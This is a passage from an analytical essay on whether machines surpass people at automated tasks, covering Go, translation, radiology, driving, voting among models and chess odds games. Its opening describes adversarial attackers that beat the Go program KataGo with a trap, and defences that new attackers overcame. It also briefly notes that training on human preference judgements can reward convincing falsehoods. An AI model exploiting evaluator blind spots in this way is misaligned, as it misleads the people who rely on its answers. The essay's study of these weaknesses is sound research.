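KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the trap was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker almost never won. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, its win rate recovered to 47%, using a slightly different version of the trap.

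In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. They first attacked newer versions of KataGo that had been trained on many more examples of the trap. They then trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, so that the defender kept facing new attacks. Finally, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual design caused the weakness. All three programs lost to newly trained attackers.

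| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice on examples of the trap, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the attackers also took fairly little computing power. The one that won 42% of its games after nine rounds took 26% of the computing power that went into the defender. A separately trained attacker took less than 5%. It won 81% of its games when the same defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when the defender used 4,096. So the defences made the programs harder to beat, especially when the programs searched a lot. The December 2023 version of KataGo also had a different weakness, which led it to give away two stones for no reason, and an attacker that exploited this won 91% of games at 512 visits.

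The defended programs learned to avoid the particular traps they had trained against, but didn't seem to learn what those traps had in common. The variations are trivial to a person, and Tseng and colleagues point out that even novices can easily learn to defend against the trap. They suspect that self-play causes this weakness, since a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore strategies that neither side uses.

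They also see some hope of a full repair. Stopping any one known attack takes little computing power, but over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as the defence. If researchers could find attacks with less computing power, they could train a program against many more of them. They might also train it against a varied population of opponents, or keep updating it while somebody is trying to exploit it. None of these was among the three defences they tested.

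### Average strength and worst-case reliability

A program's average strength depends on how well it plays the positions that normal opponents produce, while its worst-case reliability depends on the positions it handles worst. Even if those positions are rare, an opponent who knows about them can steer every game towards one. KataGo's average strength is far greater than people's, but it had no secure lead over anyone who had learned to steer it into a position it handled badly.

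Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually easy to exploit, but there are good reasons to expect the opposite. An attacker in Go has only a limited set of legal moves, and the programs are far better than people on average and have trained entirely against an opponent trying to win. These advantages did not make them reliable, so a high average score in a less well-defined field is weak evidence of reliability there.

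How much an AI's blind spots matter will depend on whether anybody is looking for them. Nobody steers a chemical reaction towards the cases that a program misjudges, so a machine could lead in much of science despite some bad blind spots. In strategy, and sometimes in persuasion, opponents have good reason to search for them. But the researchers who found a weakness in the Go program KataGo could test a fixed copy as often as they liked. Opponents would have a much harder time against a machine that they can't copy, or one whose developers update it after each defeat.

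### Learning from the machine

People could also close the gap by studying how machines play. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) looks for signs of this by using a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021.

According to Scientific American, the quality of professional Go play stayed much the same for 66 years, then began to rise after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also started to depart from familiar moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves tended to contribute less to the quality of play than familiar ones, but afterwards quality and novelty rose together. This suggests that professionals had settled into habits that were good enough against one another, and that seeing AlphaGo play led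 them to try moves they would previously have dismissed.

Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have improved" human decisions. They had no comparable group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes around the same time could have contributed. A program also graded the moves, so a player who memorises openings that programs rate highly will get better marks for those moves without necessarily becoming stronger later in the game.

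Human Go players have improved, but Scientific American doubts that they have improved enough to beat the best programs consistently. Chess players have had strong programs to learn from for longer, and the highest human rating rose by only 31 points between Kasparov's record and Carlsen's. The ring trap is the only thing people have learned from a machine that lets them beat top Go programs regularly, and it doesn't help against other people because even amateurs can see it coming.

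## Tasks where the pattern came late or has not come

Machines eventually surpassed people at almost every task described so far. The record looks this one-sided partly because of what people count as automation and which tasks they choose to study.

Here, a task counts as automated once a machine can carry out all of it, however badly. That includes chess as played by the beginner-level program of 1957, and translation during the decades when programs were clearly worse than people. If a task counted only once machines did it well enough to replace people, it would be nearly true by definition that machines surpass people at automated tasks, and the claim couldn't support a prediction about science or anything else.

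The choice of cases is harder to correct for. Researchers who ask how long machines took to beat people tend to look at tasks where machines have beaten them. Suppose people seriously tried to automate five tasks. Machines passed the best people at three of them, after 10, 20 and 30 years, and still haven't at the other two after 40 and 50 years. Someone who studied only the three successes would find that machines always win and take 20 years on average. Across all five tasks, machines have won 60% of the time so far, and the average time would be 30 years even if they won the other two tomorrow.

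A fair sample would contain every task that people seriously tried to automate, dated from the first serious attempt, with unfinished cases recorded as "not yet". *AI Performance on Human Tasks* is fairly close in spirit, because it covers five areas chosen to represent different parts of human cognition. It found that programs were consistently superhuman at poker, usually superhuman at classifying images, average and unreliable at summarising text, and worse than people at handling objects except in specific tasks. It also rates them superhuman at visual art, but only with human input, so that task wasn't automated in the sense used here. The rating for summaries is based on programs from around 2019 and is a poor guide to current language models.

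Two other kinds of selection affect which tasks machines win first. According to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from February 2025, tasks that are easy to measure are easier to automate, and machines catch up soonest at tasks that human brains are badly suited to. A cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. If the early wins came disproportionately from tasks like this, they overstate how far machines can surpass people at the remaining tasks.

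The essay also shows how quickly a list of exceptions can go out of date. Its example of a measurable task where people still beat AI was ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the coloured-grid puzzles. OpenAI's o3 had reportedly reached 92% on a public set of them, at about $2,900 per puzzle. The essay's author could usually see the key idea in five to ten seconds. By July 2026, models scored far above the average person on the second version.

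The inference sets no deadline, so a task where machines haven't yet surpassed people doesn't refute it. The strongest evidence against it would be a task where machines came close to skilled people and then stopped improving for many years, although developers kept trying. It therefore matters whether progress in translation, radiology and driving stopped or was only slower than people expected.

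### Translation

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their program translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*). In their test, bilingual raters saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and scored from 0 to 100 how accurately it conveyed the meaning. The researchers defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the program's scores and the human translators' scores.

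A weak test makes this kind of parity easier to reach, because a small sample or careless raters can hide a real difference. Hassan and colleagues cautioned that their result might not extend to other languages or subjects, that it did not mean the program was better than the translators, and that the program still made mistakes.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the raters had missed errors because they saw one sentence at a time. They took the same program's translations and asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole articles. One group saw the Chinese and judged accuracy. Another saw only the English and judged how good it was. Leaving out ties, they chose as follows:

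| Question | Text shown | Chose human | Chose machine | Human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which is more accurate? | Sentence | 86 | 103 | 46% |
| Which is more accurate? | Whole article | 104 | 74 | 58% |
| Which is better English? | Sentence | 106 | 66 | 62% |
| Which is better English? | Whole article | 99 | 44 | 69% |

Only the first result is compatible with parity, and its method was the closest to Microsoft's. The program translated each sentence separately, so it could be inconsistent in ways that raters could not see from a single sentence. In one six-sentence article, it gave the same app three different names: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". However, the raters agreed with one another only weakly and 58% is a modest majority, so the test shows that the professional translators were better, but not that they were much better.

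A second reply, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), by Antonio Toral and colleagues, places Microsoft's announcement among several "hyperbolic claims" by large developers, including one from SDL that it had "cracked" translation from Russian to English. Läubli and colleagues cite this reply for two further points, that the test needs expert translators as raters and that test sets often include articles first written in the target language. If an article was first written in English, the supposed human translation is the original, and the program has to translate a Chinese translation back into English. Läubli and colleagues avoided this by using only articles first written in Chinese.

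The 2018 claim did not hold up, but translation programs kept improving. At WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, raters judge human translations alongside the programs' output. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines the WMT comparisons in which raters mark and classify every error. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

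The 2025 contest dealt with the main objections to Microsoft's test. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional annotators judged passages in the context of whole documents, all originally in the source language. The organisers also picked harder texts where they had enough to choose from. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translators in 10.

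The results varied widely by language. Scores run from 0 to 100 and can be compared only within a row, because each language pair had its own raters.

| Language pair | Human translation | Best program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
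| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

These human translators were professionals, but not necessarily the best. Kocmi and colleagues note that translations for WMT don't always get the checking that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would. The contest shows that programs have surpassed ordinary professional work in many languages, but "superhuman" would require surpassing the best human work.

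Literary translation provides a stricter baseline. The best programs in the 2025 contest got their highest scores on fiction, but Kocmi and colleagues suspect that counting errors doesn't capture an author's voice or a reader's enjoyment. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked readers directly in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*. They had AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI translate and revise the openings of 15 recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese, each with a published English translation. Fifteen keen readers read both English versions of two books, about 8,000 words each, without knowing which was which.

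After reading whole excerpts, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, which could easily be luck. When they compared passages of about 300 words side by side, they chose the human version in 522 of 772 cases (68%), a statistically significant difference. Readers also tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human, but that bias can't explain much of the result, because they guessed correctly only 17 times in 30. They found the AI versions readable, but the quality varied more within a single book. The readers were judging the English, so the study doesn't show which version was more faithful to the original.

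There is some evidence from 2026 that people can still improve a program's translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an AI judge to rank that year's entries. Translations that people made by correcting machine output had the best average rank, 1.3, while those people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table. If human raters agree with the AI judge, translation is now where chess may have been in the freestyle years, with a person and a program together slightly ahead of the program alone.

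But an AI judge's ratings are weak evidence for this. The FACET paper points out that such a judge may be more tolerant of translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected machine output does. Automatic scores also misjudged the 2025 contest, putting a program called Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, while human raters placed it considerably lower. In Ferstler and colleagues' study, every automatic measure favoured the AI translations that readers liked less.

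### Radiology, and the difference between a task and a job

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "just completely obvious" that AI would overtake them. He has since withdrawn the forecast. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has adopted more than 250 AI models since 2016, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then.

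The hiring figures show that the advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, but they don't measure how well a program reads a scan, though people often cite them as proof that the programs fell short. Reading a scan for signs of a particular disease is one task, and success at it can be measured if later tests or other doctors can establish the right answer. A radiologist's job combines many such tasks with others, like deciding which scan a patient needs or discussing an unclear result with a surgeon. A machine can therefore be better than people at reading scans while the number of radiologists increases.

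Employment depends on demand as well as on a program's ability. Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans, and a program takes over all of it. Each patient then takes 40% as much of a radiologist's time as before, so each radiologist can see 2.5 times as many patients. If cheaper and faster scans lead doctors to order three times as many, the hospital will need 20% more radiologists, even though none of them reads scans any more. If the number of scans only doubles, it will need 20% fewer.

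To test the part of Hinton's forecast about ability, researchers have to give programs and radiologists the same scans and compare their answers with a reliable diagnosis. The eye-disease studies described earlier did this, but only for one disease in one kind of image. A radiologist looking for a tumour is also expected to notice a broken rib, so a program would need to pass many such tests before researchers could say it reads scans better than a radiologist.

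Good results on stored records may also fail to carry over to hospitals. Prospect describes work by Narayanan and Kapoor on AI systems that predict conditions such as sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and reports that these systems often fail when tried in real use. Patients, equipment and record-keeping can differ from those in the original data. This is a reason to distrust early claims of parity with people, but it doesn't suggest that programs will stop improving.

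### Driving

Self-driving cars also took far longer than people expected. Prospect attributes the delay to "edge cases", unusual situations that come up often on real roads, such as having to avoid a box that falls off a lorry or drive through snow. Developers need many hours of experience with these events as well as with ordinary traffic. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so progress in driving came late but did not stop.

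It is hard to say when driving became automated, because for years a person sat behind the wheel and took over when necessary. Crash rates from such cars measure the person and the program together. They can make the program look safer than it is if the person prevents crashes, or more dangerous if the person stops paying attention.

Rare events also make it slow to establish parity. Suppose people have one serious crash per million miles, and a driverless car is exactly as safe. If crashes happen independently, the chance that the car covers *m* million miles without a serious crash is

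chance of no crash = e^(−m)

A self-driving car that was only as safe as human drivers would have about a 5% chance of going three million miles without a serious crash. A developer would therefore need roughly that distance without one to show, at the usual standard of statistical evidence, that its car was safer than people. Deaths are much rarer than serious crashes, so showing that a car kills fewer people takes many times the distance. Chess programs could practise without endangering anyone, and this difference in feedback probably explains some of the delay in self-driving cars.

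Crash rates also have to be compared under the same driving conditions, because companies choose where their taxis operate and can avoid places or weather that the cars handle badly. If a fleet drives only on city streets in mild weather, its crash rate should be compared with that of people driving in the same conditions, not with a national average that includes icy country roads at night. Otherwise the selection effect recurs within a single task, because companies have automated the kind of driving that suits machines.

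### Weak baselines and wrong answers

A program can appear to overtake people because the people it was compared with were a poor sample, or because the test's own answers were wrong. Both problems have occurred in tests of translation. Hassan and colleagues found that some "professional" reference translations were remarkably poor. They also found that crowd workers often started from the output of online translation programs, so a program that beats one of those translations has partly beaten another program.

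Kim and colleagues found errors in between 19% and 87% of the passages in WMT's human translations, depending on the language pair. These errors matter even more when software scores programs by comparing their output with the human translation. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced names in the human translations with other names, for example crediting a painting by Vicente Siso to Picasso. None of the eight scoring methods they tested reliably detected these changes, which reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of programs.

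The ImageNet result of February 2015 has a similar weakness. Microsoft's program beat the human figure by only 0.16 percentage points, but *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that about 6% of the labels in the dataset are wrong. A person who correctly identifies a mislabelled object may lose the point, while a program trained on labels with the same kinds of mistakes may have learned to repeat them. So the program's lead could come entirely from errors in the labels.

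Wrong labels can also make a program look worse than it is. When researchers examined the mistakes of a 2016 system with an error rate of 3.3%, only 43% of them were the program's fault or came from pictures that people would find hard too. Most of the others came from labels that were wrong, nearly identical to the program's answer, or attached to something inconspicuous in the picture. The program's real error rate was therefore about 1.4% (0.43 × 3.3%). A fair comparison with people would require correcting the human score in the same way.

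The oddest case of AI outranking a human was in the 2025 translation contest, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.8 out of 100 for translating English into Maasai, a language of East Africa, and the human translator scored 9.6. Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations largely unusable, and the raters agreed with one another less on Maasai than on any other language with a reported agreement figure. A competent translator should score far above 10, so the human translation or the ratings were probably faulty. Without Maasai, Gemini was level with or ahead of the human translator in 9 of 14 language pairs instead of 10 of 15.

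In the table, a forecast counts as a first claim where nobody's measured result played that role.

| Case | First claim | Did it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | Microsoft, February 2015 | The margin was too small to trust at first. Later programs had a larger lead, but over one person's score |
| Chinese-to-English news | Microsoft, March 2018 | No, when professional translators compared whole articles |
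| Translation at WMT | Programs ahead of human translations in all three 2024 comparisons with detailed error marking | Partly. In 2025 the best programs were still behind people in 5 of 15 language pairs |
| Literary translation into English | No established claim of parity | In 2026, readers still preferred published human translations in side-by-side passages |
| Radiology | Hinton's forecast, 2016 | Hinton withdrew it, but employment figures don't settle which side reads scans better |
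| Driving | Forecasts of early success | No, it took much longer. Parity depends on crash rates under matched conditions |

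## Why machines pass people once a task is automated

The inference holds only if the causes of the machines' success are general (3), so that what worked in chess can also work elsewhere. People have proposed at least six causes. Machines are fast, have large memories and can practise far more than a person can. Developers can also copy a trained system cheaply, combine many attempts at the same problem, and use more computation to search for good decisions. These causes affect different parts of a skill, so on a given task one may help a lot and another not at all.

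### The two parts of a skill

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* divides expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation. Pattern recognition is seeing what kind of situation this is and what usually works in it. Mental simulation is working out what would happen after a given action.

Sotala illustrates pattern recognition with a case from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed, because the main fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He had recognised that the scene didn't match the kitchen fires he knew, but he couldn't explain this at the time and put it down to extra-sensory perception. With a few more minutes, he might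 have used simulation instead, asking what kind of fire would produce so much heat with so little noise.

People learn patterns through practice with feedback, which takes years. Klein found that their mental simulations also tend to involve only about three causal factors and six steps, and he suspects that working memory sets this limit.

### What machines have that people lack

Speed mostly helps with simulation. A program that examines a million lines of play while a person examines ten is more likely to find the one that wins. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* argues that AI has caught up on many recent tests in this way, by working through thousands of reasoning steps quickly rather than by having better judgment. Speed doesn't help a program that misjudges every position it examines. Speed also raises throughput, the amount of information a system produces or processes in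 a given time, and experiments on persuasion have tried to measure how much that contributes.

More memory helps with both pattern recognition and simulation. A machine can store more patterns than a person, including some that no expert would think to look for. Sotala cites software that judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. In simulation, computer models can track thousands or tens of thousands of variables, compared with Klein's figure of three for people. However, Sotala warns that working memory in a brain differs from computer memory and may depend on telling relevant information from irrelevant. If so, adding hardware would not be enough to improve it.

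Pattern recognition improves with more practice. Chess players improve most by going through grandmasters' games, predicting each move and studying what they missed when they are wrong. This is tiring, so they can do only so much in a sitting, and they can study only one game at a time. A machine with enough hardware can do the same with millions of games in parallel.

Cheap copying makes expensive training worthwhile, though it doesn't make any single machine better. When a chess champion retires, the next one has to start as a beginner, whereas a trained program can be copied. If training a program costs as much as training 1,000 people, and 100,000 copies go to work, the training cost per copy is a hundredth of the cost of training one person. Copies can also split up a problem. Human teams do this too, but Sotala points out that each member has to learn much of the same background, and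 that they can share what they find only as fast as they can read and write. But all copies have the same faults, so a trap that beats one copy of a Go program also works against the others.

Search uses extra computation to improve decisions by simulating more of their possible consequences. But the possibilities multiply with each move. If every chess position had 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 810,000 sequences, and looking eight ahead would mean checking about 656 billion. A program therefore also needs pattern recognition, to discard most moves without following them and to judge the positions where it stops searching. Deep Blue used 480 custom chips and only narrowly beat Kasparov, while modern Stockfish, which combines search with neural networks, could run on a laptop and would easily beat a stronger champion than Kasparov. *We're Finding Out What Humans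 are Bad At* credits this combination for today's large lead, though programs without neural networks had already surpassed the best human players.

Search also requires reliable predictions of consequences. The rules of chess determine exactly what position follows from each move, but a program that simulates a conversation is only as accurate as its model of how people behave. Looking further ahead with a bad model can add detail to a plan without improving it.

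### Combining many attempts

Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five judges it is right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven about 92%. This improvement requires judges who are better than chance. If each were right 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right 35.2% of the time.

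Independence matters as much as accuracy. The judges below are all still right 70% of the time, but the way their mistakes overlap differs from row to row:

| When the judges make mistakes | Majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| Never two on the same question | 100% |
| Independently | 78.4% |
| Always all three together | 70% |
| Always exactly two together | 55% |

In the last row, voting increases the error rate. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that, in general, a majority can be wrong more often than its average member, but never more than twice as often.

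Adding more judges does not solve the problem of shared mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for *N* judges who are each right with probability *p*. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges, the share of them who are right varies from question to question with a variance of

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The variance shrinks towards zero as *N* grows if ρ = 0, but never falls below p(1 − p)ρ for any fixed positive ρ. *N* judges with correlated mistakes give the same variance as only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones.

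Estimates from many language models can be worth very few independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. At that correlation, thirty estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.69.

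Larger models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. Voting among models may therefore help less as models improve.

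In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This gap may come partly from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. But when models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select that answer.

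Voting, or taking the most common answer from many attempts, works better when mistakes are more random, as they can be when one model tries the same problem several times. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes a 2023 method that used voting on school maths problems. The method raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points without further training, though the benefit shrinks as a model's first attempts get better.

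### Why imitation need not stop at the human level

A program that learns by imitating people can do better than they do. One way is to combine the answers of many people, as voting does, even if those people never met.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this in chess. They trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, a public chess server. The models saw only the moves and the result, never a board or the rules. Three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively.

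The important setting was the "temperature", which controls how a model chooses among moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it expects the players to. If 40% of players would find the right move in some position and the rest would make various mistakes, the model finds the right move 40% of the time. It therefore plays like an average of the people it learned from and can't beat the best of them. At a temperature close to zero, it almost always picks the most popular move, so it gets this position right almost every time, as long as no single mistake is as popular as the right move.

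At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training games. Most of the improvement came from a few positions, which fits the idea that the models were avoiding occasional blunders rather than playing slightly better throughout.

The third model did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random errors explain the gap between 1000-rated and 1500-rated players, but not the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Stronger players' moves also varied less, at least in the common positions where the researchers could measure this. If 1500-rated players mostly miss the same things, combining their votes can't correct the mistakes they share. The researchers stress that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can produce solutions no human expert could.

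There are other ways to learn more from a group than any member knows. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe three:

- *Removing errors.* This is the voting effect. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on text from 100 simulated experts on an invented world, each right about only 20% of its facts. The model got over 80% right. A majority wasn't necessary, because about 20 experts agreed on each true answer while the others scattered their votes among false ones.
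- *Choosing the right expert.* People outside a field often share the same misconceptions, so voting fails. But if lawyers write more about law than other people do, a model can learn its law mainly from lawyers and its chemistry mainly from chemists.
- *Joining facts together.* One person may know which town somebody was born in, and another may know which country the town is in. A model that has learned from both can name the country of birth, even if neither of them could.

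Combining facts matters most for science, because it can produce an answer that nobody had. But it starts from what people already know, so a system also needs a way to check whether the new answer is true.

### Practice without a human teacher

A training signal is the feedback a system uses to learn whether an attempt was good. When a system learns by imitation, an attempt counts as good if a person would have done the same. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the score comes from the rules of a game or a test of whether a program runs correctly, nobody has to know in advance how to do the task well.

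AlphaGo used both kinds of signal, first studying people's games and then playing against itself. AlphaZero used only self-play, which works as follows:

1. For each position, a neural network gives a first impression: how promising each move looks, and who is likely to win.
2. A search uses those impressions to explore the most promising lines of play, which usually produces a better ranking of the moves.
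3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules decide who won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first impressions come closer to the search's ranking and its forecasts come closer to the actual result.
5. The improved network plays the next games, so each new search starts from better impressions.

In Sotala's terms, simulation improves pattern recognition, which then improves simulation. Self-play also supplies an opponent of suitable strength at every stage, because a copy of the program is always about as good as the program. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and learns little. Self-play doesn't use human play, so improvement need not stop at the human level, and AlphaZero passed that level in chess within hours. But self-play can leave blind spots, like the trap in Go.

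Developers train language models in a similar way on problems with answers that software can check. The model makes many attempts, the software marks them, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more common. How far this can go depends on where the correct answers come from. If people had to solve every problem first, the model might become faster and more reliable than they are, but its score would not show whether it could solve problems they can't. Software that checks each step of a mathematical proof can mark a proof even when nobody has solved the problem before.

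Many tasks have no such check, so companies use human judgment. As The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes, they pay workers to choose the best of several responses and use these choices for further training. A system trained this way can still surpass its judges, because recognising good work is often easier than producing it. Someone who can't write a good joke may still be able to tell which of two is funnier. But training can improve only the qualities that the judges notice, so if they can't spot a false claim, training may reward false claims that sound convincing.

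### Do machines learn too inefficiently?

Machines usually need far more examples than people do. According to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, Magnus Carlsen became a grandmaster at 13, after less than four years of serious instruction. If he had looked at a new position every ten seconds for eight hours a day, he would have seen about 4 million in four years. AlphaZero had trained on about 1.2 billion positions, nearly 300 times as many, when it overtook Stockfish. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Stockfish was much stronger than a 13-year-old grandmaster, but people clearly become good at chess with far less practice than machines.

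The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell adds in The Yale Review that language models often fail to apply what they have learned to slightly different problems. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic problems, for example that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were smaller than average, and all the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training stopped in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and calls the problem very fundamental. She thinks people have more consistent abilities partly because they explore the world and act on it, while a language model learns by predicting text.

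One reply is that inefficient learning means a machine needs more practice to acquire a skill, but doesn't limit how good it can become. AlphaZero needed an enormous number of games, but it could generate them itself, and everyone who uses a copy benefits from that training. This reply is convincing for chess, but much weaker for drug trials that take years, or for wars, which can't be repeated a million times for practice.

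Sotala also replies that a machine may not need to interact with the world for every lesson, because there are already huge records of people talking, arguing and doing research. It can predict what comes next in a record and check whether it was right, as chess players do when they study a grandmaster's game. Sotala's other reply is that machines might learn to use data better. Some children reach professional standards with much less practice than adults, and researchers connect this with exceptional working memory and attention to detail, which Sotala thinks designers could improve in a machine. This is an analogy, and nobody knows whether the same qualities would help a machine in the same way.

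A system that learns through self-play or reinforcement learning does explore, because it acts and observes the results. Mitchell's point is therefore strongest against models that have learned only by predicting text. Models' rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2 may also count against her claim that they generalise badly.

The objection limits which other tasks we can judge from the record in chess, though it doesn't show that machines can't surpass people. A system that needs vast amounts of practice also needs vast amounts of good feedback, and one that generalises badly has to practise something very close to the real task.

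### Four conditions

If these explanations are right, machines should be expected to surpass people at a task that meets four conditions:

1. *Feedback is quick, cheap and correct.* Practice is useless if nobody can tell good attempts from bad ones. This applies to people as well. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and chess masters performed well while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers performed badly. Forecasters face similar problems every day and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts get a different problem each time and may never learn the answer.
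2. *The machine can make many attempts, or practise in a good simulator.* Feedback on one attempt a year would take centuries to add up to what AlphaZero gets in a moment. A simulator can replace real attempts only if what works in it also works in reality.
3. *The measure of success captures what people want.* Training improves the measured score, whether or not the score means anything. Mitchell describes a program that seemed very accurate at recognising skin cancer in photographs. It was more likely to call a mark malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because doctors had often placed rulers next to malignant ones. Its score was high, but it had partly learned to detect rulers.
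4. *There is headroom.* If the best people are already close to the task limit, more practice and more search have little left to improve. People's own failures are a poor guide to how much headroom exists. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a good theory, although the weather itself had not become more predictable.

Machines may still surpass people at a task that fails one of these tests. Zhang and colleagues' chess models surpassed the players whose games they learned from, without any feedback on whether their moves were good. Poor feedback also holds people back, so in a field where experienced professionals are hardly better than novices, a machine may not have to be very good to beat them. But without reliable feedback, it would also be hard to tell that the machine had beaten them.

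The four conditions fit the record so far. Chess and Go meet all of them, but driving lacks quick feedback and safe practice, and literary translation lacks a measure that captures what readers care about. This is weak evidence for the conditions, though, because anyone drawing up such a list already knows which tasks took longest.

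## Is there a limit near the best human performance?

Critics of the inference most often object that many tasks have a *human cognitive ceiling*, a limit near the best human performance that no system could go far beyond.

People who argue about such a ceiling may have any of three limits in mind:

- *What an unaided brain can do.* Memory, speed and the length of a life all restrict it, and it has changed little in thousands of years.
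- *What people can do with tools and institutions.* Writing, instruments, computers and the division of labour have raised this limit enormously.
- *The task limit.* No person or machine could do better than this with the same information.

In multiplication, the unaided brain falls far below the limit of the task. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head. A person with a calculator reaches the limit, because they get the exact answer and no machine can improve on that.

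A human ceiling exists on a task only if the best people, with whatever tools the comparison allows, are close to the best performance possible on that task. Facts about the brain can't show this, because they concern only what people can do unaided.

### How much room games leave

In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, and many children learn to play that way. A supercomputer can at best draw against such a child. It could still beat careless opponents more often than the child does, by choosing moves that make errors more likely. So a machine can't surpass the child in results against perfect play, but it may in results against ordinary people.

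Chess leaves far more room above the best human play. Strong players sometimes even up a game by giving *odds*, which means starting without one of their own pieces. Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, has given odds to many leading players since 2024. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster David Navara, with an extra knight, beat the program 7–3 in March 2024. The developers then trained a network specially for odds games, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). In December the new version beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's.

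Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, reported several later matches in two forum threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025). The Leela Chess Zero project published further results in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

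| Date | Opponent | Leela started without | Person's time | Score (person–Leela) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
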